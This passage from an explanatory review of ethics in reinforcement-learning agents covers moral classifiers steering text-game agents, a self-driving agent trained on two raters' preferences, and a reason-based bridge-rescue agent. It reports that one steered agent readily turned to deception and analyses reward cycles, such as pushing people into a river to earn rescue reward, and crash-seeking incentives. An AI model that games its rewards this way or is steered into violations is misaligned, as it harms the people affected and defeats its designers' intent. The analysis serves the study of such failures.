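Even when the classifiers favoured wrongdoing, total violations fell from 162 to about 110. The most likely explanation is that any interference takes the agent off the path it has learned through each game, because the classifiers don't take points into account. The agent then plays more like a random one, with fewer points and fewer violations. Whether the classifiers favour or oppose wrongdoing changes the total by only 7 to 11 violations at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, compared with a total fall of about 60.

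Steering has a clearer effect on the violation it targets. At a weight of 0.8, the deception score was 71 when the classifier discouraged deception and 159 when it encouraged it, compared with 142 for the plain agent. But each steered agent targeted only one kind of violation. The agent that scored 50 for killing at full weight tried to avoid only killing, whereas the artificial conscience scored 102 while restraining every kind of violation at once. Agents that killed less also tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in these games.

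The scores behind these averages also varied widely between games. The plain agent's score for killing averaged 162 across the ten games, with a standard deviation of 190. The reductions in stealing, spying, trespassing and gaining money were not statistically significant.

### What an agent cannot learn from a late veto

Steering at the time of use can also trap an agent in a loop. A delivery robot whose Q-values don't account for disapproval still enters the short corridor and meets the objection only when it reaches the patient. If a strict veto then stops it, its best remaining move is to go back to the junction, where the short corridor still has the higher Q-value. The robot keeps going back and forth and never delivers the parcel.

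The Q-values are wrong because they are based on the robot pushing past the patient. If the veto had applied during training, and the robot had learned from the moves it could make, it would have found that entering the short corridor wastes two steps. Entering the short corridor would then be worth 20 − 8 = 12, and the robot would take the quiet corridor from the start. This may be one reason why the artificial conscience, which was active during training, reduced the score so little.

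Steering a finished agent is still useful when retraining is impractical. Training took several hours for each agent and game, whereas a new classifier can change an existing agent's behaviour immediately. For example, an operator could add a rule against spying without changing the rest of the system.

The same flexibility makes good behaviour easy to undo. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agent that had the artificial conscience towards deception at a weight of 0.8, its deception score rose from 98 to 162, higher than the plain agent's. An agent trained with an ethics term in its reward would be equally vulnerable to this kind of steering, which needs only the agent's action probabilities, however it learned them.

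## A driving agent trained on two people's moral preferences

The moral classifiers in the text games scored one act at a time. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to choose between two courses of action. They learned an ethics term from these choices and added it to the reward of an agent for self-driving cars. The agent takes over only when a crash is imminent and braking can't prevent it. It then stays on course, swerves left or swerves right.

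### Turning choices into a reward

The raters saw pairs of trajectories and said which was more ethically appropriate. A neural network, the reward model, gives each action in each state a score R. As in MORAL, the Bradley–Terry model then predicts how a rater will choose between actions A and B from the difference R(A) − R(B).

Suppose the car is heading for three pedestrians and would instead hit one if it swerved left. If the network scores swerving at 0.5 and staying on course at −0.5, the difference is 1, and the probability that a rater prefers swerving is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

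Training then corrects the scores. If the rater chooses swerving, the gap grows in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the rater chooses staying on course, it shrinks in proportion to 0.73, so a surprising answer has more effect than an expected one. Over many answers to the same question, these corrections balance when

R(A) − R(B) = ln(share who chose A / share who chose B)

A 73 to 27 split gives a gap of 1, a 90 to 10 split gives 2.2, and an even split gives 0.

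The agent learns from a weighted sum:

0.3 × base reward + 0.7 × learned reward

The base reward covers basic safety and takes the place of the task reward. Mbrice and colleagues call the learned preferences the dominant signal, but whether they dominate depends on the size of the two rewards as well as their weights. The learned rewards are rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then limited to between −3 and 3. With a weight of 0.7, the ethics term always lies between −2.1 and 2.1. Mbrice and colleagues give no scale for the base reward, which has a weight of 0.3. If it deducted 20 points for some manoeuvre, the weighted loss of 6 points would outweigh anything the raters preferred.

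Rescaling can also make a weak signal look strong. Scores of −2, 0 and 2 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do scores of −0.02, 0 and 0.02. If the raters had answered almost at random, the network would have learned only small, mostly accidental differences, and rescaling would have made them as large as differences that reflect strong preferences.

### Two hundred unavoidable collisions

Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. A codebook defines the right answer as the action with the fewest casualties. The right answer was to swerve left in 100 scenarios, stay on course in 60 and swerve right in 40.

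The preferences came from two people at a college who had never formally studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics. Mbrice and colleagues wanted untrained moral intuition, so they did not ask the raters to follow the codebook.

After two million training steps, the agent trained on these preferences chose the codebook's answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). It never swerved left. A program that always swerved left would have matched the codebook in half of the 200 scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the learned reward and trained the agent directly on the shaped environment reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent, and it swerved left again.

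These two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is the accuracy at the end of training and the other is a peak. The 90.3 per cent figure also cannot be a single score on the 40 test scenarios, since 36 correct answers make 90 per cent and 37 make 92.5. But chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. With 17 correct answers out of 40, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the agent's accuracy is about 29 to 58 per cent.

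The second result shows that the agent could learn to swerve left, so something about the learned reward must have stopped it. The cause could be the raters' answers, how the program processed them, or how the network was trained. The environment reward presumably penalises casualties, which the codebook also counts, so the result doesn't show that people are poor moral teachers.

Mbrice and colleagues also trained a "Kantian" agent, for which the right answer was to stay on course in all 200 scenarios. It scored 100 per cent, but so would a program that always stayed on course, whatever the scenario. They therefore treat this condition as a check on their software and not as evidence that an agent can learn Kantian ethics. They say the result rules out a software failure as the cause of the other agent's low score. However, a fault that affected only swerves, such as confusing left with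 right in the preference data, would not have shown up in this test, because the right answer was never to swerve.

### Whether the raters preferred inaction

Mbrice and colleagues think the agent faithfully learned what the raters wanted. In their account, the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm, even when redirecting it would have reduced casualties. The researchers connect this preference with omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting.

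People do show omission bias. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of just under half a standard deviation, though with a wide margin of error and some signs of publication bias. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgements of morality and blame. Some evidence also suggests that training can introduce or strengthen the bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024) found that language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Its comparison of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that the bias came from fine-tuning them as chatbots.

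The driving agent's choices don't fit a preference for inaction, though, because it often swerved right. If the 40 test scenarios had the same mix of correct answers as the full set, the agent should have swerved left in 20, stayed on course in 12 and swerved right in 8. It chose correctly in 17 scenarios without ever swerving left. Even if it was correct in all 12 where it should have stayed on course, it must have correctly swerved right in at least 5 others. An agent that had learned to avoid acting would have failed those. Raters who dislike redirecting harm also have no obvious reason to object to swerving left but not right.

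Self-sacrifice could explain some swerves, but it usually requires the car to act, so it is nearly the opposite of inaction. If staying on course counts as inaction and swerving as self-sacrifice, the two explanations together fit almost any pattern of choices. It is also unclear when self-sacrifice would be a wrong answer, because Mbrice and colleagues say in one place that the codebook aims to minimise total casualties and in another that it aims to minimise pedestrian casualties. If only pedestrians count, driving into a wall to spare them is correct no matter how many passengers die.

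They cite surveys as evidence that people's moral principles differ from what they reward in practice. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) found that 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23 per cent approved when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian. But when participants imagined themselves and a relative in the car, their median likelihood of buying one that minimised casualties was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. Participants also opposed laws requiring cars to minimise casualties.

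This inconsistency doesn't explain the driving agent's behaviour. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked participants what was moral, a question close to the one Mbrice and colleagues asked their raters, they endorsed minimising casualties. When asked what they would buy, participants shifted towards protecting themselves, not towards self-sacrifice.

Larger studies of driving dilemmas also give little reason to expect a strong preference for inaction. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected almost 40 million decisions from visitors to a website. The three strongest preferences were for sparing more lives, sparing humans over animals, and sparing the young. Staying on course was also among the nine factors tested, but it had a weaker effect. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* tested inaction more directly, in dilemmas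 between one pedestrian and one passenger. About a quarter of participants sacrificed the pedestrian, whichever of the two would die if the car stayed on course. The largest change in that share in any condition was from 38 to 29 per cent.

The two raters may differ from the people in these studies. A count of how often they chose to swerve left when that would have hit the fewest people would show whether they did, but Mbrice and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report how often the two raters agreed. They acknowledge that they kept no reliability statistics for the codebook, but those would have measured how consistently a different pair of people applied its rules.

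One of the paper's figure captions also gives a different explanation, "overfitting to human preference noise", which means that the network learned accidental features of the answers it had seen. If so, the raters may not have objected to swerving left. The graph fits both explanations. It shows the learned reward levelling off while performance by the codebook's standard keeps falling, which would also happen if the agent had accurately learned a preference that conflicts with the codebook.

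### An error or another moral view

Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with a casualty-minimising rule. Many people reject that rule, at least in some cases, so an agent that learned their view perfectly would get a low score. Mbrice and colleagues similarly argue that the model learned ethics as people practise it.

A designer could test this claim by keeping some of the raters' comparisons out of training. If the learned reward predicted those comparisons well but did not match the codebook, the raters would hold a different moral view and the agent would have learned it. If the reward predicted neither the comparisons nor the codebook's judgments, the training would have failed.

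A second test, which needs no more human judgements, is to swap left and right in every scenario, including the lanes, the obstacles and the people. An agent following any moral view about casualties, duties or self-sacrifice should then make the mirror-image choice. If the agent still never swerves left, it has learned something about the label "left" rather than about ethics. Mbrice and colleagues report neither test, and until somebody runs them, "never swerve left" looks more like a fault than a moral view.

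### Slips, shared bias and lasting disagreement

A reward learned from people's choices can go wrong because raters make random mistakes, share a bias or hold different values. More data of the same kind helps only with random mistakes.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how consistent people's moral choices are. In each of several sessions, 404 participants made 60 choices about which of two patients should get a kidney, and six of the cases came up repeatedly. On average, participants changed their answer to the same case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, more often when the case was difficult. If everybody held the same view but answered against it that often, the gap between the learned scores would range from ln(94/6) ≈ 2.75 at 6 per cent to ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39 at 20 per cent. These errors would make the ethics term smaller, but with enough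 answers it would still favour the right action.

Some participants simplified their decisions over time by considering fewer facts about the patients, and others may have changed their minds. Such changes are not mistakes, and averaging a person's answers from before and after one would produce a view that the person never held.

If raters share a reluctance to swerve, adding more raters won't average it out. To detect this bias, a researcher has to vary what happens if nobody acts. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down an injured deer. The first question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend will do it unless stopped, and the question is whether to intervene. If someone answers no to both, the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second, so the answers show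 a preference for inaction and not a view about the deer.

The same method would work for the car. In one version, it is heading for three people and could swerve towards one. In the other, the positions are swapped. Someone who wants the fewest casualties swerves only in the first version, while someone who prefers inaction stays on course in both. Mbrice and colleagues had no such pairs, so they can't tell a bias towards inaction from a considered view about who should be hit.

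Replacing the raters with a language model wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions, and the models chose inaction in both versions between 6 and 55 per cent of the time. The researchers had selected these pairs because they were likely to reveal the bias, and the average was 30 per cent on them but 17 per cent on a random sample of the original pairs. Models also tend to obscure disagreement among people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with 51,776 human verdicts on everyday dilemmas. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed, but when people were divided, even the best models often gave a single dominant verdict.

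Lasting disagreement, where each person keeps giving the same answer and the answers still differ, seems to be common. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses on a five-point scale for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. Ratings of the same response differed in about 85 per cent of cases, including differences of a single point. Some differences were systematic, with men rating the responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. But agreement was also low among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political orientation, so a separate reward for each group would still average over a lot of disagreement.

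These causes are hard to tell apart with only two raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, notes that even with three people per post, a 2 to 1 split may reflect a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post. If the two driving raters disagree on a comparison, their answers cancel out, whatever the reason.

### Averaging a 60 to 40 split

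Suppose that 60 per cent of a hospital's staff want the delivery robot to take the quiet corridor. The other 40 per cent want it to take the short one, because patients are waiting for their medicine. Everyone gives the answer they believe in 95 per cent of the time. A reward learned from the first group alone would favour the quiet corridor by ln(95/5) ≈ 2.94, and one learned from the second group would favour the short corridor by the same amount. If the program pools the answers, the share for the quiet corridor is

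0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

and the gap is ln(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36, about an eighth of what either group would have produced.

We now add this to the task reward without rescaling, weighting the task reward by 0.3 and the ethics term by 0.7. By taking the quiet corridor, the robot would lose 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points of task reward and gain only 0.7 × 0.36 ≈ 0.25 points from the ethics term. It therefore pushes past the patient on every trip, although most of the staff object. If the corridors were equally long, it would take the quiet one on every trip, although 40 per cent of the staff object. Which group gets its way depends on how much longer the quiet corridor is, and the weak signal doesn't produce a compromise between them.

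The pooled reward also doesn't show how strongly people feel. It would be the same if every member of staff were nearly indifferent and chose the quiet corridor 59 per cent of the time. A separate reward for each rater, like MORAL's for each demonstrator, would distinguish the two cases, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each rater.

Pooling can even reverse the order of the options. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain that when people differ, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by how often they win comparisons, not by how much people value them on average. Suppose 60 per cent of staff prefer the short corridor by 2 points and 40 per cent prefer the quiet one by 6. The average preference for the short corridor is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, so the quiet corridor should rank higher.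 But the first group chooses the short corridor 88 per cent of the time and the second almost never does, so the short corridor wins 53 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher reward.

Echenique and colleagues propose recording how long each person takes to answer, since people usually choose faster when they have a strong preference. They prove that choices and response times together can reveal the average preference, even if each person answers only one question. They tested the method on synthetic data and on choices between sooner and later payments, not on moral dilemmas. Moral choices may follow a similar pattern, since Keswani and colleagues found that slower answers in the kidney study were also less consistent. But a rater may also be slow because the decision is serious and they are thinking carefully, and the method would then underestimate the strength of their preference.

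Another option is to keep the disagreement in the training data. Ali and colleagues found that training a language model on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than training it on majority votes. Part of this gain may come from having more training examples, because a majority vote turns several ratings into one.

A forced choice between two options also can't record that a rater finds both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three chatbot responses separately. On 79 per cent of 107 prompts, at least two of the three raters accepted more than one response, so choosing a single winner would have discarded a response that most of them accepted. This figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and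 random acceptance at that rate would produce a figure of about 80 per cent. Still, the format suits an ethics term, which needs to separate permissible actions from wrong ones more than it needs to rank the permissible ones.

### One decision at a time

Each driving scenario ends after a single decision, so no action affects a later state. Mbrice and colleagues used a learning algorithm designed for longer tasks because they plan to apply it to continuous driving, but this experiment can't test whether the ethics term would teach a car to slow down before a blind junction and avoid the dilemma. It also can't reveal reward cycles or other long-run effects.

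One such effect could be dangerous, because the car may earn more reward by crashing than by driving safely. The raters compared crashes only with other crashes, and the Bradley–Terry model learns only the differences between them. Rescaling then sets the average to 0, so a crash that the raters considered better than average earns a positive reward. Suppose that in a longer task, ordinary driving has a learned reward of 0, and a crash that spares some pedestrians has one of 1.5. The ethics term for the crash is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. Unless the base reward deducts more than 3.5 points for crashing, the car earns more by crashing than by avoiding the crash. To prevent this, the designer could have the raters also compare crashes with uneventful drives.

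## A judge who gives reasons: the bridge agent

The two people who trained the driving agent chose between manoeuvres without explaining their choices, so nobody can tell whether "never swerve left" was a moral view or a fault. Requiring a judge to give reasons reduces this doubt. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents an agent that learns from objections such as "you should have rescued them, because someone was drowning". The design comes from *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024). The agent keeps a ranked list of reasons that determines when it may work on its task and which actions it may take, and the task reward has no added ethics term.

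### Two obligations and one bridge

The agent moves on a 7-by-7 grid, where a narrow bridge crosses a river between two shores. Its task is to carry a package to a square on the south shore. One person walks across the bridge, and the agent pushes them into the water if it moves onto their square. Another walks along the south shore and falls in at a dangerous spot. People in the water drown after 15 steps unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can't observe how much time they have left.

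The agent has two obligations. It must not push anyone off the bridge, and it must rescue people from the water as fast as possible. It can obey the first while making its delivery, but it must interrupt the delivery to obey the second. The two conflict when someone is drowning and another person blocks the way on the bridge, because the agent must either delay the rescue or push the second person into the water.

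### From an objection to a ranked reason

At every step the agent receives the morally relevant facts about its situation. There are only two possible facts: someone is on the bridge, and someone is in the water. A reason is a rule that links a fact to an obligation, for example:

someone is in the water → rescue them

The agent starts with no rules. Once it has some, it finds those whose facts hold and checks whether any single action satisfies them all. If none does, the higher-ranked rule wins, and if neither rule ranks higher, the agent picks one at random. The result determines what happens next:

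- If the agent has to rescue someone, a neural network trained for rescues takes control.
- If it only has to avoid pushing someone, the network trained for deliveries stays in control, but a filter called a shield blocks moves that are likely to push anyone.
- If it has no obligation, the delivery network chooses freely.

The moral judge sees the state, the facts and the action that the agent took. If the action was acceptable, the judge says nothing. Otherwise the judge names the obligation that the agent should have fulfilled and the fact that was the reason for it. Bare disapproval would tell the agent only that something was wrong. The agent adds the rule if it doesn't have it yet, and ranks it above every rule it was following at the time. Three objections are enough to teach it everything it needs here:

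| What the agent does | The judge's objection | The agent's rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers while someone drowns | Rescue, because someone is in the water | Rescue |
| Pushes someone off the bridge | Don't push, because someone is on the bridge | Rescue and don't push, unranked |
| Holds back while someone drowns beyond the occupied bridge | Rescue, because someone is in the water | Rescue ranks above don't push |

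In the third case, the agent stands at the north end of the bridge with a person on the next square. The rescue requires it to move down, the one move that "don't push" forbids. It happens to pick "don't push", so the shield blocks the downward move and the delivery network steps left instead. After the judge objects once, the agent changes only the ranking, with no return gap to overcome. The next time the two rules conflict, it moves down and pushes the person on the bridge into the river.

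### A thousand deliveries

Dargasz used a program with both rules and their ranking built in, rather than a human judge, to give the feedback. The rescue and delivery networks trained for 3,000 episodes each, and the shield trained on 30,000 random positions. The agent then received feedback for 100 episodes and learned both rules and their ranking.

The agent delivered the package in all 1,000 test episodes and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which someone ended up in the water. It pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, once for each conflict it detected. On a larger map with three bridges and four people, it carried out 568 rescues in 577 such episodes, with 40 pushes and 40 conflicts.

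For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent on a weighted sum of task and ethical rewards, using Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method to find the weight. A weight of 0.53 was enough to make the agent behave ethically if it always started from the same position. For it to behave ethically from every position, the weight had to be 3.56, because an agent one step from its destination gives up the most reward by turning back. On the larger map, the calculation had not finished after two hours.

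On the small map, the reward-trained agent behaved better. It delivered every package, rescued someone in all 874 episodes in which a person was in the water, and pushed nobody. When the bridge was occupied, it waited a step and still reached the drowning person in time. It also went to the dangerous spot in advance and waited for the person to fall.

Dargasz regards this as overfitting. The agent had learned that there was always enough time and that people always fell in at the same place, and neither would be true of a real river. The judge's ranking is based on the assumption that nobody knows how long a drowning person has. The objection is reasonable, but the experiments don't show that the reason-based agent would do better on a real river. Dargasz considered the rival method unsuitable for environments with random outcomes, so tested only the reason-based agent in those.

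In that test, every run began with the conflict, and each collision had a 50 per cent chance of pushing the person into the river. When a drowning person had a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step, the agent pushed someone in 456 times in 1,000 runs and completed 761 rescues. At 30 per cent, it pushed someone in 450 times and completed 413 rescues. If a one-step wait is enough to clear the bridge, as it was for the reward-trained agent, waiting would reduce the drowning person's chance of survival by a tenth in the first case and three tenths in the second. It would also spare the other person a 50 per cent chance of being pushed in. A judge might well want the agent to wait in the first case and hurry in the second, but the fixed ranking makes it hurry in both.

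### A penalty only for the push itself

The reasons specify what the agent should achieve but not how. The networks learn how to achieve it from rewards, which Dargasz wrote by hand, so numbers still shape the agent's moral behaviour.

The shield's training penalised an action only if it pushed someone into the water. The judge also expects the agent to stay off an occupied bridge, and to stop if it is already on one. The trained agent walks onto the occupied bridge and stops only when its next move would hit the person. The judge objects, but the agent already has the rule "don't push", so it disregards the objection. The feedback can correct the agent's list of reasons but not how it applies them.

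The rescue network has a similar fault. The judge wants the agent to save whoever fell in first, but the network learned to save whoever is nearest. So after pushing someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, the agent turns back to rescue the person it pushed.

If the rescue network had earned a point for each person it saved, it would probably have learned to push people in so that it could pull them out again, which is a reward cycle. Dargasz foresaw this and gave the reward only when nobody was left in the water, so pushing in another person when one was already there would only delay the reward. The tests showed no such behaviour.

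Even this reward has loopholes. In a training episode that starts with nobody in the water, the network can get the reward by pushing someone in and then rescuing them. The finished agent can't do this, because the rescue network takes control only after someone has fallen in. The published formula, taken literally, also gives the reward when the last person in the water drowns, because the program removes drowned people from the map. The test figures suggest that the code didn't reward drownings this way.

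Dargasz proposes learning these rewards from human feedback too, so that the judge shapes both the agent's reasons and what counts as fulfilling them. This could correct the behaviour on the bridge, but it would also bring back the problems of turning approval into numbers. For example, if the judge praised every rescue, the agent would again receive a reward per rescue, which Dargasz had avoided.

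The alternative is to write each obligation in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until", and derive the reward from the formula. Dargasz expects this to reduce reward hacking, but cautions that the reward may not reflect a moral judge's feedback. However, it might produce better rescue strategies than a judge would think of. Dargasz suggests starting from a formula and refining it with feedback, but tested neither approach.

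### Reasons and numbers in a new place

The delivery robot can't tell from a penalty for pushing past the patient whether to avoid the patient or the corridor, and the penalty stops working in a building where the detour is too long. If the judge objects "because a patient is in the way", the robot learns which fact matters, and the resulting rule applies however long the detour is. The robot can also cite this reason to justify what it did. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* notes that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no justification beyond "it maximized the reward".

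But a rule is useful in a new place only if the agent can still carry it out. Dargasz tested this by changing the map after training. In one test, the dangerous spot moved from the shore to a bridge. In the second, a person blocking one of two bridges moved to the other.

| Result before any retraining | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues after the dangerous spot moved | 99 in 396 episodes | 61 in 791 episodes |
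| Pushes after the person changed bridges | 438 in 1,000 episodes | 195 in 1,000 episodes |
| Deliveries after the person changed bridges | 1,000 in 1,000 episodes | 477 in 1,000 episodes |

The reason-based agent still had the right rules in both tests, but in the first, its rescue network sent it to the old spot. In the second, its shield had never learned that the other bridge could be dangerous, so the agent pushed the person in without detecting any conflict. It did this more than twice as often as the reward-trained agent, although the reward-trained agent reached its destination less than half the time.

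Separating reasons from skills made the agent easier to repair. To fix the first problem, Dargasz replaced only the rescue network, whereas the reward-trained agent needed a new weight and complete retraining. The second problem was harder to fix. A new shield stopped the pushing but cut deliveries to 586, because the delivery network kept trying to use the blocked bridge. That network had to learn a new route with the shield switched on. In an earlier test, an agent trained without its shield delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes, for the same reason that a late veto can leave the delivery robot going back and forth.

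A number can also express how strongly a reason favours an action, which the ranking leaves out. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, philosophers almost universally agree that one reason can favour an action more strongly than another. The bridge agent records only which rule takes priority, so it would push three people off the bridge as readily as one, and would do so even if the rescue was almost hopeless.

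One remedy Dargasz suggests is to let the ranking depend on the likely outcome. If waiting leaves a good enough chance of a rescue, "don't push" comes first, and otherwise "rescue" does. Someone then has to decide how high a chance is good enough, which again means choosing a number with moral consequences, but this number would be part of a stated rule that people could see and dispute. Another remedy is to split the duty to rescue, with "rescue before they drown" ranked above "don't push" and "rescue as fast as possible" below it. The agent would then wait whenever it had time, provided it could estimate how much time it had.

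### Contradictory judges and missing words

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be inconsistent, and leave the problem to future research. Under their published procedure, a single contradiction could do lasting damage. Suppose one judge has taught the agent to rank "rescue" above "don't push", and a second judge objects when it pushes someone. The agent adds the opposite ranking without deleting the first, so each rule outranks the other. A rule is binding only if no conflicting rule outranks it, so when these two conflict, neither is binding. The agent then has no obligation, and the delivery network can steer it into the person on the bridge.

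Further objections wouldn't help, because each one ranks a rule above those the agent was following, and in this situation it isn't following any. Conflicting scores in an ethics term would at least average out. Dargasz's judge was a program that never contradicted itself, so the experiments couldn't reveal this fault.

A human judge would also have to watch the agent closely enough to name the obligation and the reason each time, which is more work than saying "bad". Dargasz adds that somebody must decide who has the authority to judge, and suggests involving ethicists and starting the agent off with a few widely accepted reasons. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues present a later version of the design in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), where the judge can be a user, an expert committee or a set of agreed principles. They illustrate it with an AI therapist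 that has to weigh confidentiality against a patient's safety. They mention early implementations for reinforcement learning and language models, but leave the empirical evaluation for later.

The judge is also limited to reasons that the agent can recognise. In the bridge example, the designer fixed two facts and two obligations in advance, and trained the networks for both obligations before the agent learned either rule. Dargasz admits that this contradicts the aim of an agent that adapts to new reasons. A judge could not object that the person on the bridge was a child, because the agent has no label for children. In a hospital, a designer would need to add detectors for sleeping patients, wet floors and urgent medicines, and often a new network for each new obligation. This approach therefore requires a list of facts that may be as long as the endless list of penalties Wu and Lin wanted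 to spare designers.
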